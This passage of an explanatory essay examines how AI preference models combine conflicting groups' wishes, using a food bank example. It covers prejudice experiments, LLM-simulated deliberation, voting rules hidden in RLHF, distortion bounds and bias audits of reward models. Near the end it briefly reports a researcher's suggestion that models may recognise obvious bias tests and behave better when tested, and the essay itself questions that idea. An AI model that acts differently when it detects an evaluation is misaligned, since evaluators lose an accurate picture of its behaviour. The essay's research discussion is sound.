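More replies wouldn't show that knowledge causes the difference. The five well-informed people may like short trips because they live near the warehouse. The method compares different people and assumes that less informed people would think like well-informed people if they learned the same facts. The quiz can also be biased. If most of its questions are about fuel and storage, a resident who knows which neighbours are skipping meals may score zero.

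A better test would be to give the facts to a random half of a group of minority residents and then ask the whole group the same question. The difference between the halves would show how the facts change the answers of the people whose views the staff are trying to predict.

### What changes prejudice in experiments

Researchers have run many such tests on attitudes to immigrants. Americans often overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. If this mistake causes hostility, correcting it should reduce the hostility. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported seven survey experiments in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). People who received the correct figures lowered their estimates, but their attitudes hardly changed.

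In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal had more success with five facts that covered immigrants' characteristics as well as their numbers. Attitudes towards legal immigrants improved, especially among people who started out more hostile, and the change was still visible a month later. Some prejudice therefore responds to information, but an AI would need to know which false beliefs matter.

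Conversations can change people's attitudes when arguments don't. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested one kind of conversation in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), a trial with 501 voters in the Miami area. Canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Feelings towards transgender people improved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least three months.

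Kalla and Broockman reported three larger experiments in 2020, involving 6,869 voters. In the first, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. Adding a non-judgemental exchange of personal stories produced an effect of 0.08 standard deviations that lasted for at least four months. An effect of that size would move someone only from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

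These results make it hard to say what "better informed" means. A model that gives people only facts and arguments might predict little change in their prejudice, while one that also gives them stories might predict some. Brandt could say a story makes the facts vivid, but a critic could reply that it changes people's feelings without telling them anything new, and that moving stories can also encourage hatred. Whoever designs the procedure has to decide which stories count as improvements.

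Organised deliberation has modest effects too. America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters in 2019 and gave them balanced briefings. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a 0–10 scale, with a drop of 0.37 among Republicans and 0.07 among Democrats. These figures compare answers before and after the event, so they don't show how long the change lasted. They also measure hostility between parties, which is different from racial prejudice.

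A ten-minute doorstep conversation or a few days of discussion falls far short of the idealisation in CEV. But these experiments show that factual corrections often leave prejudice in place, so it is risky to assume that more knowledge would eliminate it.

### Using language models to idealise

Several researchers have asked language models to simulate people who learn and deliberate. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that models might help people reach reflective equilibrium, but might also produce polished compromises that hide disagreement, or vague principles that don't specify whose interests must give way.

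Simulations of short-term deliberation can at least be compared with what real people did. Wali and Tayyab gave five models the profiles of participants in America in One Room, then asked them the survey questions before and after a balanced briefing. None of the models reproduced the small fall in hostility:

- GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 made them less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants.
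- DeepSeek V3 barely changed their answers.

The researchers then replaced the policy briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in the real participants. A change in simulated views is therefore poor evidence that a model has correctly predicted how the information would affect a person. The real participants also talked to one another, so the comparison is not quite like for like, but Wali and Tayyab got similar results when they showed models one another's answers.

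Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They put six simulated Koreans in each discussion and varied how many began on each side. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended with similar views whether they started all on one side, evenly split, or all on the other.

The model's own leanings may explain most of the groups' agreement, even though it looks like the convergence that supporters of CEV hope for. On five of the seven questions, the real population's view lay outside the range where the groups ended. In five of the six models tested, groups also finished in nearly the same place when the participants couldn't see one another's arguments. If the model's leanings do explain most of the agreement, idealising people with a language model could replace their different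 starting points with a single bias that would look like consensus.

The team also simulated a real deliberation from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 simulated participants from real survey records and ran the simulation with six models. Support after discussion ranged from 31% to 49%, so with every model the result was the opposite of the panel's decision. The simulated discussion was much thinner than the real one, with no experts or moderators.

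The stated source of an argument also affected whether simulated people switched sides. When Jang and colleagues presented an opposing argument as something the simulated person had said earlier, between 81% and 93% switched. In every model, fewer switched when the same argument came from another participant than when it had no source. A developer could therefore steer the idealised view by writing part of the person's supposed reflections.

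A safer approach is to keep the real person involved. Habermolt is a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers their views, and takes part in discussions while they are away. Users can correct anything the agent writes for them, and each week they get an email about something that may misrepresent them. The user therefore makes the final decision, as Yudkowsky thinks a friend should when someone offers them help.

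Even so, agents can make their users sound alike. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar opinions were within each discussion, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when they had first interviewed users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similarity is an indirect measure of accuracy. Still, if an agent fills gaps in its knowledge with a standard answer, it will misrepresent people with unusual views the most.

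### If people would never agree

Some critics think the search for an idealised consensus is a mistake. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They cite research on disagreements that persist despite more education and information. For example, some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think it means giving according to need or effort.

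People also disagree about what makes a good argument. Leibo and colleagues (2024) note that many communities distrust long chains of hypothetical reasoning because such chains leave room for self-serving conclusions. An AI that extrapolates everyone's preferences using its designers' reasoning style would therefore favour people who already think that way. Leibo and colleagues would put more effort into courts, negotiation and shared norms, which help people live together without agreeing.

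Supporters of CEV can answer the charge that it needs complete convergence. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings, and the AI should act only on the first. But acting only on shared wishes offers little protection against discrimination. If idealised people agree about survival and still disagree about whether a minority deserves equal treatment, the AI may have no mandate to help the minority.

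*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) instead proposes that developers train AI to be competent, subject to the fixed constraints that it be factually accurate, honest and lawful. People's values can shape what the AI does within those limits, but even their idealised wishes can't override them. If CEV showed that humanity would welcome a kind lie, such an AI would still refuse to tell it.

The parts of the proposal about accuracy and honesty fit well with inferring what people would want if they knew more. Any such inference already depends on accurate facts, and developers can test accuracy today. A fixed requirement of honesty also prevents an AI from manipulating people into the views it predicts they would eventually hold.

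The floor is weaker against prejudice that doesn't depend on false beliefs. Kazeev and Phan say it would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but they don't directly require equal treatment. They use "lawful" mainly to mean supporting rules that apply predictably and without arbitrary exceptions, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. A food bank could truthfully announce that minority districts will get fewer loads, competently deliver what it promised, and follow the same rule every week. If no law forbade this, the managers would need to add a requirement of equal treatment themselves and defend it on moral grounds.

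## Combining preferences when groups disagree

Well-informed people with no ill will toward each other may still want different things, and a preference model has to combine their wishes into one decision. Weighting the sample can give the food bank's minority exactly 20% of the influence on the data. But how often the minority gets its way depends on the rule for combining preferences, and under several common rules it never does.

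This problem didn't show in the food bank's earlier votes, because nearly half of the majority sided with most of the minority. To isolate the effect of the rule, suppose that everyone in the 80% scores delivery sites one way and everyone in the 20% scores them another way, although real groups are never so uniform. The two groups will still agree about many pairs of sites, so the useful measure is how often the minority wins the disputed pairs, those the groups rank in opposite orders. If residents vote on each pair separately, the majority wins every disputed pair.

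### Averaging the two groups' weights

An obvious compromise is to average the weights in people's scores, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for self-driving cars. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how this affects a minority.

They treat each group's weights as an arrow pointing towards the kind of site the group likes best. Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. The difference between two sites is also an arrow, and a group prefers the site at its tip if it points within 90° of the group's own arrow. The minority's share of disputes then follows in four steps:

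1. Assume that differences between sites are equally likely to point in any direction. Groups whose arrows are φ degrees apart then disagree about φ/180 of all pairs.
2. The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. If it is θ degrees from the majority's, it reverses the majority's choice on θ/180 of all pairs.
3. All of those pairs are disputed, because an average cannot overrule two groups that agree. They are therefore exactly the disputes that the minority wins.
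4. Dividing one fraction by the other gives the minority θ/φ of the disputes.

To find θ, lay the majority's arrow along the horizontal axis and give both arrows a length of 1. The average is 0.8 of the majority's arrow plus 0.2 of the minority's, so:

tan θ = 0.2 sin φ / (0.8 + 0.2 cos φ)

Averaging gives a minority less influence the more it disagrees with the majority. The minority wins close to its fair 20% of disputes only when the groups nearly agree (19.6% at 30°). If the groups are 90° apart, θ is 14.0° and the minority wins 14.0/90, or 15.6%. At 150°, θ is only 9.1° and the minority wins 6.0%.

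These figures assume that everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also let each group report whatever weights would pull the average closest to its real view. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average on its own true arrow. Against a 20% minority, it never has to tilt its report by more than 14.5°. The minority's best reply is an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, and the two exaggerations cancel out. So if there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group could do better by changing only its own, the majority wins every dispute. For a 20% minority, a stable pair exists whenever the groups are less than about 165.5° apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

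Feffer and colleagues argue that group members do not need to coordinate, as long as each person knows the group sizes and the direction of the average. Few people comparing delivery sites in a one-off survey would know either. The result is more worrying for a procedure that the food bank repeats every year and publishes in full.

Other rules remove the incentive to exaggerate. One uses the median of each weight instead of the mean, but the middle person always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 20% minority then wins 20% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying, because a lie matters only if the liar is picked.

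| Rule | Minority's share of disputes, groups 90° apart | Groups 150° apart | Both groups answer strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the weights | 15.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 20% on average | 20% on average | 20% on average |

Economists have called random dictatorship unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn. These problems are more serious when the lottery is held rarely. If the food bank drew a new resident for every delivery, the minority would win close to a fifth of disputes each month. But if it drew one resident to choose the site of its only new depot, the minority would have a four-in-five chance of getting nothing.

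### A voting rule inside the reward model

Developers of language models usually fit one Bradley-Terry score to everyone's pooled comparisons, a method of statistical estimation that is also a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, here the share of people who prefer an option to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

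Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that options that win more often get higher scores. The software adjusts each option's score until no small change would improve the fit. At that point, the option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so an option with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

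The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. Real reward models instead calculate all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, when such scores are linear, they can rank answer B above answer A even if every annotator prefers A.

Borda count sometimes protects a minority. Suppose there are six possible answers, and 80% of people rank A first and B second, while the other 20% rank B first and A last. If a first place earns five points, a second place four, and a last place none, A averages 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 points. B averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 and wins, although 80% of people prefer A.

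That protection depends on the other four answers. If they are near-copies and the developers merge them into one, A wins by 1.6 points to 1.2. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the data can decide whether the minority's objection prevails. One remedy gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers then have to decide how similar two answers must be to count.

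Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example, A wins all five of its head-to-head votes, so the minority's objection has no effect.

### Why comparisons hide intensity

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

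The error can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant leaves 80% of students worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20%, who are low-income, better off by 10 units each. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But only 20% of students choose the answer that does. To match that 20%, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a score difference of ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.4, so training pushes the chatbot away from mentioning the grant. If each low-income student gained 1,000 units instead of 10, the students would give the same answers and the score difference would still be −1.4.

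Real people are less consistent, and because they make more mistakes when they care less, their inconsistency gives some information about how strongly they care. Suppose each student's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The well-off students then choose the answer with the grant 27% of the time, and the low-income students almost always do. Overall, 41.5% of choices favour mentioning the grant, and the score difference shrinks to about −0.3 but still has the wrong sign. A student who would gain 5 units already chooses the answer with the grant more than 99% of the time, so a gain of 10 would look almost the same in the data.

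Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always rank options by average benefit using only comparisons from anonymous people, however many comparisons it has. The usual fitting method does rank them correctly under some conditions, such as when people's disagreements are distributed the same way around every option. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet that condition, because a few people care enormously about one option.

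Asking for ratings instead of comparisons would record how strongly people feel, and a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns the average rating. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who knows that strong feelings count has a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much benefit a rule can lose

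Calling the chatbot's choice an error assumes that the average benefit is the right goal. A 1955 theorem by Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF, is one argument for that goal. If individuals and society both choose consistently under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. People who care about equality may reject this conclusion. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 units to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the first answer scores higher if people's utilities are multiplied together, which is another standard measure.

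Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept average utility as a minimum standard and measure how far each method can fall short of it. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. In their model, each person values each option between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer. With a β of 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

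Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a 20% minority values one special option at 1 and all the others at 0, while the majority values the special option at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With a β of 5, the special option wins almost exactly half of its comparisons:

0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8% = 50.1%

The data therefore show what is practically a tie between all the options. But the special option has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest. A method that sees only ties has to guess, and if there are many options it will nearly always guess wrong, losing a factor of 2.5. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the construction in the proof.)

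If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below this when there are many options:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For a β of 5, the limit is about 2.5. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks options at random with carefully chosen probabilities, achieve this limit exactly. Borda count, and so RLHF, does worse, but its distortion is at most the square of the limit, about 6.4. These are worst cases, and a typical loss may be much smaller, but developers can't tell from the comparisons alone how close they are to the worst case.

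Developers also keep the trained model's answers close to the original model's, and RLHF's worst case can then grow exponentially with β. In the example that proves this, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer C, which the original model almost never gives. Answers A and B are rarely compared with each other, so their scores depend mainly on how they do against C. The trained model has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B, which a tiny minority loves, over A, which the large majority mildly prefers, so RLHF's errors can also favor a minority.

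In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. If the two match, and the developers cap extreme scores, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers can therefore address the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers sampled from the model they are about to train. But the result concerns the average over all users, so it guarantees nothing to a particular group, and the unavoidable loss of 2.5 in the example remains.

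Asking each person for two comparisons can reduce that loss. If half the answers favour A and half favour B, single answers can't show whether nobody cares or two equal camps feel strongly. If everyone is asked twice, people who don't care and choose at random will give matching answers half the time. People who choose their own side's option 90% of the time will give matching answers 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). People may remember and repeat their first answer, so a survey would do better to use two different but related pairs and a model that links them. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can then reveal the full mix of preferences in the population, under fairly mild assumptions. Developers could use that mix to pursue any goal they chose, including a more equal one.

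To benefit from several comparisons per person, developers have to record which answers came from the same person and stop using the usual voting rules. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit still applies to any rule that gives no more than an even share of the probability to an option that loses every head-to-head vote. Borda count and maximal lotteries both satisfy this condition, which sounds reasonable. But the Pell Grant answer loses its head-to-head vote, so a rule that recommends it must sometimes favour an option that most people vote against.

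### Putting the worst-off group first

Several proposals replace the hidden Borda count with a rule that developers choose openly, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' scores.

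Choosing the response that gives the worst-off group the highest score requires knowing which group is worst off, and preference comparisons cannot establish that. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one group's comparisons determines only the differences between that group's scores, so each group's zero is a convention. Suppose mentioning the Pell Grant lowers well-off students' score by 1 and raises low-income students' score by 10. If leaving it out counts as 0 for both groups, mentioning it puts the well-off students at −1, so the rule favours leaving it out. But if low-income students start at −10, mentioning it raises the lowest score from −10 to −1, so the rule favours mentioning it. Developers have to judge for themselves how well off each group is to begin with.

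Small groups also supply little data for their own reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, report that with MaxMin-RLHF the minority came close to parity with the majority only once its share reached about 20%. Their alternative learns one set of features from everyone's comparisons and separate weights on those features for each group. Like pooling survey replies, this helps most when the groups have something in common.

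They tested both methods on simulated groups. In the first task, a model completed film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also had a weaker preference for short ones. In the second, a model solved school maths problems. Both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. The last row gives that score for MaxMin when the researchers supplied the true preferences.

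| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep was clearly better for minorities of 10% or less. For a 20% minority like the food bank's, it did better on reviews but worse on maths, so the best method may depend on the task. MaxMin's maths scores also fall between 1% and 5% before rising again, which makes 20% a doubtful threshold. Neither method came close to the scores in the last row. Formulas generated all the preferences, so real groups with internal disagreements might be harder to serve.

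A rule that always puts the worst-off group first also has an ethical problem, because it allows any loss to everyone else as long as nobody else becomes the worst off. If that group is 1% of users, a tiny gain for them outweighs a large gain for the other 99%.

### Proportional shares and lotteries

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that under the usual rules a small shift in preferences can completely change a model's answer. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model trained without any penalty for departing from its original behaviour always gives the first. They want the model to give each answer roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

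Random dictatorship would do that, but it requires each person's first choice, and pooled comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each answer first. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on that number. If an answer's worst head-to-head result is 30%, no more than 30% of people can have it as their favourite. Their method calculates this limit for every answer and chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its limit. With two answers and an 80–20 split, the limits are 80% and 20%, so the minority's answer appears exactly a fifth of the time. With more answers, the probabilities only approximate the share of people who rank each answer first. The method doesn't require anyone's group membership, which is an advantage when people don't want to disclose it.

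A model trained with the proportional method often gives answers most people like less. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method's choice beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, whereas RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee proportional shares and always choose an option that beats every other head to head. A setting in their method lets developers trade one goal for the other.

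Proportional answers work well for questions of taste, such as which film to recommend, but badly for questions of harm. If 20% of annotators fail to recognise a slur, that doesn't justify a chatbot using it 20% of the time.

Maximal lotteries also use chance, but with probabilities chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat them in an average head-to-head vote. This is useful when the majority's preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because any fixed choice would then lose to another option. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the same goal by having it compete against versions of itself.

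However, if one answer beats all the others, a maximal lottery always picks it, so a united majority of 80% wins every dispute and the chatbot never mentions the Pell Grant. The rule with the best possible guarantee for average utility can still deny a 20% minority its preferred answer in every dispute.

### Different answers for different people

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If it mentions the Pell Grant only to low-income students, the average gain rises from 1.2 units to 2.0, and nobody loses.

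Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to separate groups. Training separately for each group is easy if the groups don't overlap, but an older, low-income woman belongs to several groups and can get only one answer. Their method learns a single policy that takes all of a user's memberships into account. With enough data, the policy's distortion for every group stays within the limit that previously applied only to the whole population. The method needs one comparison per person, but the number of people developers must ask depends on the size of the smallest group.

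They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and checking the results against ratings they had held back. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 8% better than what its members got (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 28% better under Nash learning (1.28).

The system has to know each user's groups both during training and when it answers. For the Pell Grant, it would have to ask about family income or guess it, and a wrong guess would hide the grant from a student who needs it. Halpern and colleagues add that personalized answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

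Personalisation also can't resolve a dispute over something people have to share. The food bank can send each resident a different newsletter, but it can't send the same load to two sites or build one depot in two places.

### Minimum guarantees

For scarce goods, managers can guarantee each affected group a minimum amount and let the combined preferences decide the rest. Unlike every rule so far, this also protects people whom nobody surveyed, because the minimum doesn't depend on how anyone voted.

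The effect of a guarantee on total deliveries is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the food bank's drivers could make 30 deliveries a day if they served only majority sites. Six guaranteed deliveries to minority sites, at 50 minutes each, take half of the drivers' 600 minutes and leave time for 15 others, so the total falls to 21. Each guaranteed delivery replaces two and a half deliveries to majority sites. Residents can then argue about whether six is the right number, knowing how many deliveries it displaces. They can't use the combining rule to choose the number, because a majority that wins every dispute would set it at zero.

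### When the minority is hostile

All these remedies give a minority more power than a majority vote would, and some minorities would use it to hurt people. Random dictatorship, which looked like the fairest rule in the table of disputes, is also the fallback in the bargaining scheme that Thomas Cederborg criticised. Under that scheme, if 1% of people want a hell for everyone else, they can demand the whole future in exchange for leaving the others unharmed.

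The hostile group can be smaller if the hell it wants is worse. Let p be its share of the population. Everyone else values a good future at 1 and the hell at −H. If negotiations fail and a random person decides, the expected value for the others is (1 − p) − pH, which is negative once p exceeds 1 / (1 + H). If H rises from 100, as in the original example, to 1,000, a tenth of a per cent of the population is enough to make it negative.

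Putting the worst-off group first has a similar weakness. People who suffer when others do well will look like the worst-off group whenever everyone else is thriving, and the rule will then give priority to relieving their suffering.

Yudkowsky hopes that a minority's strong, settled wish can sometimes prevail over a weaker one that more people hold. The low-income students need this, but a rule based only on strength would also favour a minority who intensely hate their neighbours. In Dworkin's terms, the students' wish is personal and the hostile group's is external. Designers who want intensity to count therefore need to filter preferences, as Dworkin or Harsanyi does, before combining them, and any hatred the filter misses will still count at full strength.

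They can also change what happens when people fail to agree. If the fallback is that everyone keeps what they have now, a hostile group can't threaten anyone with a random draw. But anyone who benefits from the present arrangement can block a change. In the example of the two equally hungry districts, West could keep its 40 loads and leave East with 20 by refusing every offer.

A guaranteed minimum limits both dangers. Suppose each district is sure of 25 loads and, if talks fail, the managers choose a resident at random to divide the other 10. West can no longer keep 40 by refusing to negotiate, and if the resident chosen hates East, East still gets at least 25.

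## Testing a finished model for bias

The food bank's staff have now chosen their respondents, fitted the scores and picked a rule for combining them. Before they use the model to distribute food, an auditor who didn't build it should check it. Every standard test misses some kinds of bias, so the auditor needs several. The auditor should also write down what would count as a failure before seeing any results, because with enough tests it is easy to find one that the model passes.

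### Accuracy by group

The auditor holds back some respondents' answers while the staff fit the model, then checks what share of those answers the model predicts correctly. Suppose the model predicts 85% of answers correctly for the majority and 55% for the minority, which is little better than tossing a coin. If 95% of the test sample belongs to the majority, the average is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 55% = 83.5%. Anyone who sees only the average will think the model works well.

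Splitting the figure by group exposes the problem, but small groups give rough results. With one answer from each of 50 minority respondents, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50), or about 14 points. A sample that size can establish a 30-point gap but would miss a 10-point gap more than half the time. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 380 minority respondents. Asking 50 people ten questions each is a poor substitute for recruiting more people, because a model that predicts one of a person's answers wrongly will tend to get their other answers wrong too. If the correlation between errors about the same person is 0.1, those 500 answers give only as much information as 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 260, independent ones.

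A model can predict both groups' answers accurately and still be biased, because the held-back answers used to test it can contain the same prejudice as the answers it was trained on. They can also contain the shared bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among stressed raters.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on nine reward models, using the ratings in PRISM. For each of nine characteristics, it measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. The gap was 8 to 16 points for religion, 4 to 8 for ethnicity and 1 to 6 for gender.

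The figures for religion look worst partly because there are more religious groups, some of them small. If an auditor measured ten groups with a standard error of 3 points each, the best and worst would differ by about 9 points on average even if the model served all ten equally well. With two groups, they would differ by about 3 points. In one of the nine models, a 10-point religious gap was not significant, while smaller gaps between world regions were significant in the other eight. The evidence for regional and ethnic gaps is therefore stronger, though the significance tests treat comparisons as independent, and most participants supplied many of them.

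*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with opinion surveys instead of ratings. It converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people much better than others, but the order of the groups, from closest match to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less education, and poorly matched groups with more extreme politics. This may partly result from the method, because a model whose scores barely differ between answers produces nearly equal percentages, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members are divided. Telling the models which group to represent made almost no difference. Most of the data date from 2024, so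 newer reward models may behave differently.

### Dialect and the cost of repairs

Accuracy can also depend on how someone writes. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 test items in which one answer was known to be better and used software to rewrite them in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When someone asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN away higher when the question and answers were in African American Language.

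Some of the drop may come from the automatic rewriting, since people who knew the dialect had rated similar rewrites only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. All 17 models scored the machine-written dialect texts lower than the mainstream originals, but the results were mixed on pairs written by people. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference. That comparison isn't ideal either, because the human-written texts had no prompts, which reward models are normally given.

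Reducing a gap between groups can make the model worse overall. Li and colleagues trained reward models to give similar scores to answers written from different groups' viewpoints, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In one model, the average gap between groups fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but its scores on four general tests fell by 5 to 11 points. A model that gave every answer the same score would have no gap, but it would be useless. An auditor should check whether a gap closed because the model improved for the worst-served group or because it got worse for everyone else. Zhao and colleagues tested a different repair, training specialised copies of the model for minorities, which avoided this loss in overall performance on constructed users.

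### Paired cases

In a paired test, the auditor copies a case, changes only the protected trait and compares the two results. Since nothing else differs, any consistent difference must come from the trait. The food bank's model would always pass because it has no input for the district, so a site 25 minutes away gets the same score whichever group it serves. The auditor never compares a 25-minute site with a 10-minute one, so the test can't detect prejudice reflected in the weight on travel time.

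Paired tests are more informative for language models, which can infer someone's race or sex from a name. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models divide $10,000 between people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. Some prompts repeated the same appeal under different names. Most models then split the money equally, and the average gap between White claimants and other racial groups was $36. In other prompts, each name came with a different story. Lukk rotated the names so that every race appeared with every story equally often, to measure the effect of race without any single prompt looking like a test. The average racial gap rose to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

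Lukk concludes that obvious pairs understate bias. That may be right, but some of the increase could be due to chance. The averages ignore which group came out ahead, so random differences push them up. Those differences can be larger when the stories vary. Repeating the test with names from only one race would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

The results also depended on the task. When the models rated appeals one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants on a five-point scale. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than White claimants and Black claimants about level with them. An auditor who used only one task could therefore have reported bias for or against non-White claimants, depending on the task.

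Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and included a control with names from a single group. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found in hiring, but their tests in lending and triage were too weak to do so.

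Lukk suggests that the equal splits may occur because models recognise an obvious test of racial bias and behave well. Vohra and Ravikiran's results also cast doubt on this explanation. The models gave tied ranks to every set of applications that differed only by race, but they did the same when the applications differed only by a hobby or neighbourhood. They may therefore just be giving otherwise identical applications the same rank. The order of the candidates affected their ranks at least as much as race did, with the first on the list gaining about a tenth of a place.

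Vohra and Ravikiran also tested what their audit could detect by adding biases of known size to the triage results. The audit estimated a bias of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a bias of 0.10 from zero. The food bank's auditor could run the same test by subtracting half a point from every minority site's score in a copy of the model. If the audit misses the bias in the copy, finding no bias in the original is only weak evidence that the original is fair.

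### Opposite biases that cancel out

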